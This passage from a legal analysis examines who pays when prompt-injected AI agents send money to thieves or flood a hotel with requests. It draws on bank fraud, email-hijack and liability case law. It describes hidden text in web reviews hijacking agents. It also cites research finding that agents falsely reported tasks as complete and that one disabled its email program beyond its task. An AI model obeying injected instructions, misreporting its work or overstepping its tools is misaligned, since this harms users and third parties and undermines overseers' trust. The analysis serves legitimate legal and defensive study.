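The bank had software that scored each transaction for risk. Patco's usual scores ranged from 10 to 214, and the first theft scored 790. But a high score only triggered the customer's security questions, which the bank had already set the system to ask for every transaction over $1. Patco's employees typed the answers at least once a week, so any malware on their computers had many chances to record them. Nobody at the bank monitored the scores or called Patco, which learned of the thefts from a notice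 that arrived by mail six days after they began. The court emphasized that these failures together made the bank's security procedure unreasonable, and that no single one would necessarily have done so.

The court did not order the bank to pay, and it left open whether Patco had responsibilities of its own. The bank settled that November for about $390,000, which covered the missing money and interest, according to the law firm Mintz (2012).

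A bank with a reasonable security procedure can still bear the loss if it does not deal fairly with its customer. In *Experi-Metal Inc v. Comerica Bank*, a Michigan metal company's controller followed a link in a fake bank email in January 2009 and entered the company's login details. Over about six and a half hours, a criminal sent more than 90 payment orders totaling $1.9 million, most of them to places such as Russia and Estonia. To fund them, the criminal moved money between accounts and created a $5 million overdraft in an account that normally had a zero balance. The bank recovered all but about $560,000.

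Judge Duggan had already found the security procedure reasonable, but he ruled for the company in June 2011 because the bank had not proved that it acted in good faith. It had not adequately shown how a bank that deals fairly with its customers would respond to such an attack, and Duggan was inclined to think such a bank would have stopped the transfers sooner. The ruling depended on the bank's burden of proof, so it doesn't mean that every bank must monitor accounts for fraud. Duggan was not persuaded that fair dealing required monitoring in 2009.

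These cases would give the building firm only limited help. Passwords and device checks distinguish the customer from a thief, but an injected agent would pass them because it is the customer's own software on the customer's usual computer. Patco's thieves used an unfamiliar device and internet address, and they sent unusually large sums to strangers. The building firm's payment would stand out only for its new recipient and perhaps its size. The firm could rely on *Experi-Metal* if the agent had sent 90 payments in a morning, but a single payment of $40,000 looks like ordinary business.

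The bank also has a better chance of proving that the customer authorized the order. The building firm gave its agent the login to pay invoices, whereas Patco never gave the thieves permission to use its password. The firm would answer that it had authorized payments to suppliers, not thieves, and that software can't be a legal agent.

Article 4A lets a customer shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer. The customer must show that the thief neither gained access to its equipment for sending payment orders nor got the necessary information from a source it controlled, whether or not the customer was at fault. A thief who steers the firm's agent has arguably gained that access. The firm could not avoid these rules by suing the bank for negligence, because *Patco* held that Article 4A displaces such a claim.

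### Turning down a second approval

The closest case to a user who switches off an agent's confirmations is *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, decided by the Eighth Circuit in 2014. Choice held buyers' money until real estate sales closed. Its bank offered "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and a second approves it with a separate login. Choice declined and signed a waiver acknowledging the risk. It also declined a daily limit on transfers.

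In November 2009 Choice forwarded the bank a warning about phishing and asked whether it could restrict foreign transfers. The bank could not block only those, so it recommended dual control again. Choice refused, explaining that one employee was often alone in the office. The following March, a thief used a virus to get an employee's password and imitate the employee's computer, then sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

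The court held that Choice must bear the whole loss, because an informed customer that rejects a suitable precaution for convenience takes on the risk. It found Choice's staffing excuse weak, since a second employee could have approved a morning payment that afternoon. It also rejected Choice's argument that a person at the bank had to review every order. The court revived the bank's claim for legal fees under a clause in the contract, so refusing the precaution could cost Choice more than $440,000.

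A confirmation request protects an agent's user much as dual control protected the bank's customers. The court reasoned that only one in every few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks on it, so two employees are unlikely to fall for the same scam. If each employee independently had a one in 3,000 chance of falling for it, the chance that both would is one in nine million. People approve bad requests much more readily than one time in 3,000, but even an inattentive user helps. If hidden text takes over an agent on 10% of hostile pages and the user approves one bad payment in five, the thief succeeds on only 2% of the pages.

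If the building firm's bank had offered to hold the agent's payments until a person approved them, and the firm had refused in writing, the firm would be in nearly the same position as Choice. Usually, though, the confirmation setting is part of the agent's software, not the bank's. Under Article 4A, courts consider only procedures that the bank and the customer agreed on, or that the bank offered and the customer declined in writing. The bank therefore could not treat that setting as a precaution the firm had refused.

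The travel company could use the reasoning in *Choice Escrow* if a customer who had switched off confirmations sued it for the $4,000. It would have to show that the customer understood what they were turning off. The escrow company, Choice, had read about the scam, heard the bank's recommendation twice and signed a waiver. A customer who clicks "always allow" on the twentieth request of the day decides much less deliberately.

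The user may never have declined the protection. In *Patco*, the bank argued that its customer, Patco, could have turned on email alerts, but doing so meant opening a "Preferences" tab, then an "Alerts" tab, and completing several more steps. Patco claimed it had never seen the option, and the court left the dispute for trial. A deployer whose agent comes with confirmations switched off would have the same difficulty showing that the user declined them, especially if the setting is hard to find.

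### Who pays after a hacked email?

The building firm's supplier still wants the $40,000. Courts have dealt with this situation many times in cases that didn't involve AI, where a hacker posed as a seller by email and told the buyer to pay into a new account.

In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer agreed to buy twenty Ford Explorers from another for $736,225. A hacker had got into the seller's email account and set up rules that hid the buyer's messages from the seller's sales manager. Posing as the manager, the hacker asked for a wire transfer to K.B. Key Logistics in Texas. The buyer paid, collected the cars and learned a week later that the seller had received nothing.

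The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again simply because the seller had not received the money. The Sixth Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Siler, reversed and sent the case back for trial. The court said the loss should fall on the party best placed to prevent the fraud, and it expected the trial judge to divide the loss if both parties had been careless.

The opinion drew on two earlier cases. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment*, a buyer sent $570,000 to a hacker after receiving new bank details that conflicted with those it had used before. The buyer bore the loss because it should have checked with the seller. In *Bile v. RREMC*, a lawyer knew that someone had tried to divert a client's $63,000 settlement and did not warn the defendants. Two days later the defendants' law firm paid the money to the hacker, and the court did not make the defendants pay again.

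More recent decisions have gone against the payer. In *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025), Smyrna mailed two checks totaling about $267,658 to an impostor who had emailed a new name and a new address in another state. Schultz, the real creditor, ran its business from a shared Yahoo account that the trial judge considered dangerous. But Smyrna could not prove that the shared account had contributed to the loss, so the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision that Smyrna must bear all of it. Smyrna had never called Schultz to check the change, a step the trial judge described as "a very, very simple fix".

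An Ohio appeals court reached a similar result on April 21, 2026, in *Yangtze Railroad Fasteners v. Ohio Valley Trackwork*. A customer had paid about $44,000 into an unfamiliar person's account at a bank in a state with no connection to the supplier. The lawyer Abshier reports that the court found the customer best placed to prevent the loss. The court added that Ohio would not necessarily adopt this test, which neither side had challenged.

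The building firm would probably have to pay its supplier again. It could argue that nobody could see the hidden text, but the new account number was visible in the payment order, and ordinary software could have compared it with the number the firm had used before. When a firm lets its agent pay any account named in an invoice, nobody makes the phone call that would have prevented Smyrna's loss. The firm would have a stronger case if the thief had altered the invoice in the supplier's own system and the supplier had ignored a warning, as the lawyer did in *Bile*.

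No supplier is asking the travel customer for a second payment, but the travel company might use the same test against the customer. It would have trouble naming a warning sign the customer missed, because the passage was off the screen and the customer had no earlier account number to compare with the thief's.

### Debit cards and the $50 limit

Consumers have better protection than the building firm. If the agent used the customer's debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 applies, along with Regulation E, the federal rules that implement it. When someone uses a lost or stolen card or password, a consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss owes no more than $50. A consumer who waits longer can owe up to $500. If the consumer doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, the consumer can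 owe the full amount of any transfers after that deadline that a timely report would have prevented.

Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card. A consumer who had switched off an agent's confirmations would therefore be much better off than Choice, if the law treats the transfer as unauthorized.

A transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The main exception covers anyone the consumer gave the card or another means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If you lend a friend your card for a $50 purchase and the friend takes $4,000, your bank owes you nothing. The exception does not cover someone who got the card from you by robbery or fraud.

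The bank would argue that the travel company is like the friend. The customer gave the company the card, the company's agent made the payment, and nobody had told the bank to stop. On this view, the customer bears the whole $4,000 and has to recover it from the company.

The customer would reply that the thief initiated the transfer, because the thief chose the recipient, used the agent as a tool and never had the customer's permission. Similarly, if malware on the customer's computer had made the payment, the bank could hardly claim that the customer had given the malware access by typing a password into that computer.

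The customer does better against the bank if the agent counts as a hijacked machine, because a deceived clerk would still be someone the customer had trusted with the card. By contrast, an outsider who sues the travel company generally does better if the court treats the agent as a deceived clerk.

When a company like the travel company holds the card, the bank's reading of the exception is more straightforward than the customer's. The customer's case is stronger if the agent runs on the customer's own computer, because the exception applies only to a person and the customer has given the card to nobody else. The bank could answer that the customer made the payment personally, using software as a tool. That answer is unconvincing when a stranger chose the recipient, but a court might accept it.

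Asking the customer to approve a payment makes theft less likely, but a customer who approves the thief's payment by mistake has probably initiated it, and the liability limits don't apply to transfers that consumers initiate themselves. A confirmation screen that showed only "hotel deposit, $4,000" could therefore leave the customer worse off than no confirmation at all. The customer would still have a good complaint against the travel company for leaving out the recipient's name.

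If the card was a credit card, the Truth in Lending Act limits the customer's liability for unauthorized use to $50. That limit applies only if the person who used the card lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. The bank might argue that a customer who gives an agent a card number makes the agent's payments look authorized to everyone else.

### Consumers' wire transfers and the banks' new terms

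The outcome might be different if the agent had used the customer's online banking to wire the money. In a suit by New York's attorney general against Citibank over online fraud, the bank argued that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes wire transfers, which would leave consumers with Article 4A. Judge Paul Oetken rejected this argument in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Must Face New York Lawsuit Over Handling of Fraud Scams* (2025). His reasoning fits an injected agent well, because he thought Congress wanted to protect consumers from frauds involving technology they might not understand, and to leave the risk with banks, which can bear it more easily.

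The ruling may not last. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed to hear Citibank's appeal of Oetken's holding that the statute can apply to a fraudulent order that takes money from a consumer's account in connection with a wire (Orrick, *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers*, 2025). At the hearing in April 2026, the judges seemed responsive to Citibank's position, according to Perera's *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* (2026). The appeal was still pending on May 4, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies to Online Wire* (2026), which noted that courts and regulators had historically treated wires as outside Regulation E. But the opinions in *Patco* and *Choice Escrow* both mention in passing that a separate federal statute governs consumers' wires.

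The appeal matters to anyone whose agent can use a bank account. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire* (2025) describes the federal statute as stricter on banks than Article 4A. If Citibank wins, a customer whose agent wires $4,000 to a thief could bear the whole loss, as long as the bank's login procedure was reasonable and the bank acted in good faith.

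Banks are already trying to limit their exposure. According to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, major banks are moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts, and lawyers expect agents to test the limits of existing consumer protection laws. Citibank added terms in November 2026 about customers' responsibility when they use outside AI agents. Its *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* also makes customers responsible for transfers in their name "whether or not authorized", if the bank acted in good faith and followed the agreement.

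That clause applies only as far as the law permits, which may not be far. Consumers can't sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so the clause should not defeat a claim for an unauthorized debit that the act covers. A ban on agents also would not by itself make a thief's transfer authorized. Businesses have some protection too, because Article 4A generally prevents a bank and its customer from changing the article's rules by contract. The clause could still discourage customers who don't know this from making a claim.

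### Could the hotel recover from the user?

The hotel has a weak claim against the customer. People who hire a travel company aren't liable for its mistakes merely because the company was working for them, just as a taxi passenger isn't liable for the driver's crash. The hotel could cite the Ninth Circuit's finding in the Perplexity case that the user "accesses" a site through an agent, but that finding concerned hacking law. The hotel would have to show that the customer was personally careless, and even then the economic loss rule protects the customer as much as it would a careless company.

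Under Judge Hand's comparison of burden and risk, an ordinary customer probably wasn't careless. Suppose the travel company plans 20,000 trips a year and two of them each end in a flood that costs a hotel $90,000. The expected loss is $9 per trip. Watching the agent for an hour costs the customer perhaps $25 of time, so leaving it unattended is reasonable. But reading a confirmation request for thirty seconds costs about 21 cents, and would save an expected $8.10 per trip if it prevented 90% of the floods. On these invented figures, a customer who switched off the request was careless, but only if they could have known what it was for.

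A person who runs an agent on their own computer is easier to blame, because there is no travel company between them and the hotel. The hotel's case would be strongest if the agent's owner had removed a limit on requests, or had learned that the agent was flooding a website and left it running. An owner who used the default settings and received no warning would have a much better defense.

People disagree about whether the law should expect more of ordinary users. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball asks whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of the AI systems they use. In one of his examples, an AI system makes an error that the user could not have foreseen, such as one caused by prompt injection, and the error costs an uninvolved third party money. Ball notes that the third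 party may have no one to sue if the user isn't to blame and nobody can sue the developer.

Ball prefers a contract between the AI company and its business customer, which their AI systems could negotiate for each use. A florist would get more generous terms than a hospital. The AI company would compensate its customers for certain losses and in return be shielded from tort claims. This could work well for the building firm, because it could learn before using the agent how much of a $40,000 theft the vendor would cover.

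A contract would do less for the hotel. A reader replied that the central question in the liability debate is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. Ball had suggested that contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the hotel would not take part in negotiating its share, and two businesses that want a cheap agent have little reason to be generous to it. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum, which Ball would allow, and that minimum would matter more to the hotel than the rest of the contract.

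In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) would put more responsibility on users. Krook writes about criminal law and imagines agents that hire people who don't know they are helping with a crime. Krook worries that nobody may be responsible when an agent commits a crime, for example after a prompt injection, and therefore proposes strict liability for users when the risk is common knowledge, and offenses that require intent for those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would be separately liable for harm to the public.

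Krook is right to single out people who knowingly bypass safeguards, since they choose to expose strangers to a risk that the product would have limited. The case for strict liability is weaker. A customer can't see the hidden text in a hotel review, even if they have heard of prompt injection and it could soon count as common knowledge. Strict liability might persuade some people not to use agents for trivial tasks, but for everyone else it would impose large losses at random. Two of the travel company's 20,000 bookings each year would each leave a customer owing a hotel $90,000. The company could cover the same losses by adding $9 to the price of every booking.

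## How is the loss divided when several parties could have prevented it?

The hotel can sue everyone who might have prevented the flood of requests, and if several of them were at fault, the court has to decide how much each must pay. Those amounts depend heavily on who has to cover the thief's share, because the thief is the most to blame and the least likely to pay.

Suppose, for illustration, that a jury finds the thief 60% responsible for the hotel's $90,000 loss, the travel company 20%, the vendor 10%, and the review website and the customer 5% each. To get this result, the hotel would have to overcome every defense described so far, which is unlikely against the website and the customer.

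### Who pays the thief's share?

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The travel company owes $18,000, the vendor $9,000, and the website and the customer $4,500 each. The hotel recovers $36,000 if all four can pay, and it bears the other $54,000 unless somebody finds the thief and the thief can pay.

Under joint and several liability, the rule that could leave one botnet owner paying for a whole attack, the hotel can collect the full $90,000 from any one of them. That defendant can then seek contribution, meaning partial reimbursement, from the others. If the travel company paid everything and got contribution from the other three known parties, it would still lose $72,000, its own share plus the thief's. If the travel company went bankrupt, the hotel could still collect $90,000 from the vendor, although the vendor was only 10% to blame. Under several liability,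 the hotel would get $18,000 from the three remaining known parties.

Many American states have abolished or restricted joint and several liability as unfair to defendants with small shares of the fault. It is less obvious that a careless defendant should pay less because a criminal was also involved. In the Colorado Supreme Court case *Slack v. Farmers Insurance Exchange* (2000), an insurer sent Julie Slack to a chiropractor for a second opinion on her injuries, and he assaulted her. Another customer had already accused him of sexual assault. The jury put Slack's damages at $40,000 and assigned 60% of the fault to the chiropractor and 40% to the insurer, the same split as between the thief and the four known parties here. The trial judge therefore reduced the insurer's liability for these damages to $16,000.

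Slack argued that a careless party should bear the whole loss when the other wrongdoer acted on purpose. The court disagreed, by four votes to three. It thought it would be odd for the insurer to pay more if the chiropractor meant to hurt her than if he was merely careless. That is a fair point about blame, but it gives little weight to the fact that the insurer was at fault because it had exposed her to this very danger. The chiropractor was also a known person who had settled with Slack before the trial, whereas the hotel has nobody to settle with for the other 60%.

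The American Law Institute's Restatement on apportionment supports Slack's position. Under Section 14, a person who is liable for a "failure to protect the other from the specific risk of an intentional tort" must pay the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as their own, even in a state that otherwise uses several liability. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock would owe an assaulted tenant the attacker's share too.

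An Indiana appeals court adopted this rule, section 14, in 2012, according to Case Clips (2012), a newsletter for the state's judges. The state's supreme court rejected it the next year in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Rucker, 2013), a suit against a property owner who had failed to protect a visitor from a criminal. Indiana's legislature had told juries to count intentional acts as fault, and it had abolished both joint and several liability and the right of contribution. Rucker, writing for the court, thought it would be incongruous to make the owner pay the criminal's share without letting the owner recover it from the criminal. Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota also limit a careless defendant's liability to its own share in such cases.

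Other states have refused to compare carelessness with a deliberate wrong. Rucker cites decisions from Kansas, Florida and Tennessee, where courts thought defendants should not be able to reduce their liability by pointing to the crime they had a duty to prevent. In 2023 Florida's legislature told juries to count the criminal's fault in suits against property owners, but that change doesn't cover software. If a court leaves the thief out of the comparison, the four known parties' shares must add up to 100%, so each share becomes two and a half times as large.

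| Rule | Travel company | Vendor | Review website | Customer | Most the hotel can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, thief counted | $18,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $36,000 |
| Several liability, thief left out | $45,000 | $22,500 | $11,250 | $11,250 | $90,000 |
| Section 14, applied only to the travel company | Up to $72,000 | $9,000 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability | Up to $90,000 | Up to $90,000 | Up to $90,000 | Up to $90,000 | $90,000 |

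The travel company could argue that section 14 doesn't apply. A limit on requests also protects hotels from ordinary software bugs, so the company would say that leaving it out was general carelessness, not a failure to guard against a "specific" intentional wrong. The hotel would respond by citing the published warnings about prompt injection. The hotel would also have to show that the thief meant to disable its booking system and wasn't just indifferent to the damage.

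California's rule would suit the hotel better. Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, introduced several liability only for non-economic harm such as pain and suffering. Lost bookings are economic harm, so the hotel could still collect all $90,000 from one defendant. Intentional wrongdoers such as the thief generally cannot use the proposition to reduce what they owe, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits*. English law also lets a victim collect the whole loss from any party liable for the same damage, and that party can then seek contribution from the others.

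In a state with several liability, the hotel's lawyers should focus on the percentages of fault, because every ten points the jury moves from the thief to the travel company are worth $9,000 to the hotel. Rucker notes that Indiana's supreme court had earlier upheld a verdict that put more fault on a careless landowner than on the attacker, since the jury could have thought the crime was impossible without the owner's carelessness. The hotel can make the same argument about an agent with no request limit. The defendants will try to shift fault back to the thief, and also to the hotel for accepting thousands of checks from one source. Any share the jury assigns to the hotel will reduce its award.

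### If the review website is immune

The review website will probably have a complete defense under Section 230, so someone else will have to bear its 5% share. Under joint and several liability, the hotel can still collect $90,000 from the travel company. But contribution is normally available only from someone who was liable to the victim, so the travel company could not recover $4,500 from the website. The travel company's final cost would rise from $72,000 to $76,500.

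Under several liability, the hotel's recovery depends on whether the jury may still assign fault to the website. Under Indiana's statute, juries must consider everyone who contributed to the harm, whether or not the claimant could have sued them. The website would then keep its 5% share, which nobody pays, and the hotel would recover at most $31,500. If the jury has to ignore the website, the other shares grow slightly and the three remaining known parties together owe about $33,158.

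The hotel could argue that Section 230 itself requires the second result, because blaming the website for a stranger's review treats it as the publisher, which the statute forbids. The travel company would reply that nobody is asking the website to pay. Only $1,658 depends on this point in the example, but much more would if the jury had put 30% of the fault on the website.

### How contracts move the loss afterwards

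The defendants may already have agreed who will ultimately pay. A vendor's contract usually caps the vendor's liability to its customer and includes indemnities for certain third-party claims.

OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement protects the vendor more than the deployer. OpenAI indemnifies its business customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property. Customers indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to their own applications, which would include an agent like the travel company's. Each side's total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct.

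Suppose the vendor in the example used these terms and the travel company had paid it $6,000 over the year. In a state with several liability, the vendor would pay the hotel its $9,000 share and then demand that money back from the travel company. The travel company's cost would rise from $18,000 to $27,000 before legal fees. If it sued the vendor under the contract for supplying a model that was easy to hijack, it could recover no more than $6,000 unless the vendor had been grossly negligent or worse. The travel company's best defense against the indemnity is that many American courts won't make one business pay for another's carelessness unless the contract clearly requires it.

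People who use a vendor's own agent accept similar terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what its agent features do and for "transactions made on your behalf". Users must also set appropriate limits, review what the agent does and monitor their accounts. These clauses don't mention prompt injection, so a user whose agent paid a thief could argue that the payment was made on the thief's behalf. Courts often read an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it. OpenAI would point to the user's broader duty to supervise the agent.

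Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", which include anything the service does on the user's behalf. They also tell users not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy, which is difficult if the agent sends money before the user can check. The terms cap Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the user paid in the previous six months. A subscriber paying $20 a month who lost $4,000 could recover at most $120 from Anthropic.

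The user also indemnifies Anthropic against claims arising from those actions. If a subscriber's agent had flooded the hotel and the hotel had sued Anthropic, the contract would let Anthropic recover the whole $90,000 and its legal fees from the subscriber. These terms also cover Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two of Anthropic's agent products, when people use them through individual plans. Consumer law may prevent a company from enforcing such terms in full, particularly in Britain and the EU, and Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions restrict them.

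Products still in testing come with even less protection. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a business customer gets no indemnity for a beta service and can recover at most $1,000 or its fees for the previous twelve months, whichever is less. OpenAI's 2025 agreement excludes all liability for beta services. A travel company that builds its agent on a preview release should expect to bear nearly all of any loss.

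None of these terms binds the hotel, because a contract generally limits the rights only of those who agreed to it, so the vendor can't use the travel company's cap against the hotel's negligence claim. But the hotel may have agreed to a cap of its own. A business that supplies product listings under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, for example, accepts a $1,000 cap on OpenAI's liability. If the hotel had signed similar terms with the vendor, the vendor might argue that the cap also covered damage by its agents, though the hotel could reply that the flood had nothing to do with its listings.

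An indemnity is also worth only as much as the party that gave it can pay. If the travel company is bankrupt, the vendor must pay its share of the hotel's loss without reimbursement.

### Insurance

Many businesses would first look to their general liability policy, which pays when they injure someone or damage property. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI. An exclusion applies only if the insurer adds it to the policy, so two travel companies with otherwise identical policies could differ in whether they are covered for such a claim.

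The exclusion matters less to the hotel than it would to someone whose house an injected agent had burned down, because general liability policies don't usually cover purely financial loss anyway. The travel company's best argument for coverage would be that the standard definition of property damage includes loss of use of undamaged physical property, such as the hotel's server. The insurer would reply that the failure was in software and data, which the standard wording doesn't treat as physical property. Even if the company won that argument, it would probably not be covered if the policy contained the AI exclusion. It could argue that the loss arose from a missing request limit and not from AI, but courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly.

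A technology errors-and-omissions policy is a better fit because it covers financial losses that a faulty service causes to others. Insurers have also begun to sell separate AI coverage. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, cites a liability product for small businesses that Munich Re's subsidiary HSB announced in March 2026, and suggests that insurers charge less for agents with good safeguards. In the earlier example, confirmations reduced the expected loss from $188,000 a year to $18,800, so an insurer covering all of that loss would have good reason to charge a company without confirmations about ten times as much as a company with them. If the insurer charged both the same, the company without confirmations would have little reason to add them.

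The hotel may have its own insurance. Cyber policies often cover income lost when an attack interrupts a business, usually after a waiting period of several hours. The insurer would then pay the hotel without requiring proof that anyone was careless, and could take over the hotel's claim against the travel company.

### Proving that an injection happened

No single party is likely to have all the evidence. The hotel's server logs show when the requests came and which internet addresses they came from, but not why the agent sent them. The review website has the hidden passage, unless someone has deleted it. The most useful record is probably the travel company's log of what the model read and did, if it kept one. The vendor may have its own copy of the model's inputs and outputs, linked to the travel company's account.

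The hotel would want to show that the passage entered the model's input and that the agent began its repeated checks immediately afterwards. An expert could then run the same task many times with and without the passage. If the flood occurred only when the passage was present, that would be good evidence of injection, even if it didn't occur every time.

The agent's own account of events is poor evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't. One agent that had no tool for deleting an email disabled its email program instead, without properly checking that the secret it was supposed to remove was gone. A court should therefore prefer a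 record of what the agent did to the agent's account of it.

The hotel needs to act quickly because these records may be deleted. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes a business customer's content within thirty days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep the data. For certain models, Anthropic's business terms let it keep inputs and outputs for safety reviews, even if it had promised the customer not to store them. That might preserve the evidence, but Anthropic doesn't promise outsiders that it will. The hotel should therefore send both companies the same preservation request it sends the review website, which would make a later deletion much harder to excuse.

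A victim who doesn't know whose agent caused the damage has a harder problem. The victim can see the agent's requests but not the account behind them, while the vendor can see the account but doesn't know which session did the harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose linking the requests to the account with a "canary", a distinctive signal in something the agent will read. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants the canary, notes when the agent reads it, and asks vendors to search their logs for that short period. The vendor whose logs contain the canary can then identify the account.

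A random reference code is enough if the agent's owner isn't trying to hide. In the tests, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had put into conversations and test servers' responses. Ordinary web page processing sometimes removed the codes before they reached the model, but even when another language model extracted the text, the best-placed visible codes got through more than 60% of the time.

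An owner can strip out such codes to avoid detection, so Chocron and colleagues also tested combinations of ordinary features, such as a page's purpose and style. With five features per page, the method found 96.9% of marked web pages but also wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. At that rate, a vendor with 10,000 unrelated sessions during the period would get about 1,060 false matches. A stricter setting would reduce these to about 23 but find only 76.7% of the marked pages. In conversations, an owner who knew the full list of possible features and rewrote them cut the detection rate from 96.4% to 19.2%. A match is a reason to investigate an account, but it doesn't prove who was responsible.

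The hotel would probably need only the simpler method, since the travel company has no reason to disguise its agent. The hotel might not even have to plant a code. Chocron and colleagues note that any sufficiently long text can serve as one if it is unique during the search period, and a booking system's replies may already contain unique session numbers. If a vendor still had its logs, it could search them for those numbers after the flood had ended.

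The researchers tested the method on synthetic conversations, archived web pages and isolated servers, not on a vendor's real logs. It can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on their own machines, and it works only if vendors agree to search. It identifies the agent's owner, not the thief, so someone still has to find the injected text in the records to establish that the owner was another victim.

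### Two ways of deciding who was responsible

Even with complete records, a jury needs some basis for assigning 20% of the loss to one party and 10% to another. AI companies often describe agent security as a "shared responsibility". The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* assigns tasks according to what each party controls. Developers should work on defenses against injection, deployers should restrict permissions and watch for unusual behavior, and users should decide how much to trust an agent with. Tool providers and the websites that agents visit also have roles.

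This is sensible security advice, and a jury could use it to identify what each defendant failed to do. But it doesn't address who should pay when several of them fail, or what happens to the share of an attacker nobody can find. It also fits the hotel badly. A defendant could argue that the hotel shares responsibility because it runs a website that agents visit, although the hotel never chose to deal with the agent. The vendors' contracts divide responsibility much less evenly, making the user responsible for the agent's actions.

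Yao proposes a more definite method, in which a court examines the step that caused the harm. The court would use the logs to determine whether a person had set a goal, whether the step was a recognizable way of pursuing it, whether the agent's permissions covered it, and whether the agent took a high-risk step without asking. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, because the man chose the goal but not the method. Responsibility should therefore fall mainly on whoever built or deployed an agent that could make such a commitment without confirmation.

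On this approach, the travel company or the vendor would be responsible for the $4,000 deposit, not the customer, because paying a deposit is a recognizable part of planning a trip and nobody asked the customer to approve it. The flood is harder to classify because checking for rooms serves the customer's goal, but checking one hotel thousands of times doesn't. Yao would probably call that "autonomous drift", for which the developer would be strictly liable under product liability law.

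That classification could leave the hotel worse off, because product liability in most states doesn't cover lost bookings. It is also inaccurate, because the agent acted on a stranger's new instruction rather than drifting on its own, and none of Yao's four main examples involves an attacker. The hotel would do better to use Yao's questions to find out who could have stopped the flood, and then sue that party for negligence.

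Yao's proposal on missing records would help the hotel more. If a company controlled the logging and kept inadequate records, a court could treat this as evidence of defective design or make the company disprove the hotel's account. Under current law, a federal judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them, and this does not cover records that the company never made. Under Yao's proposal, the travel company could no longer benefit from knowing as little as possible about what its agent did.
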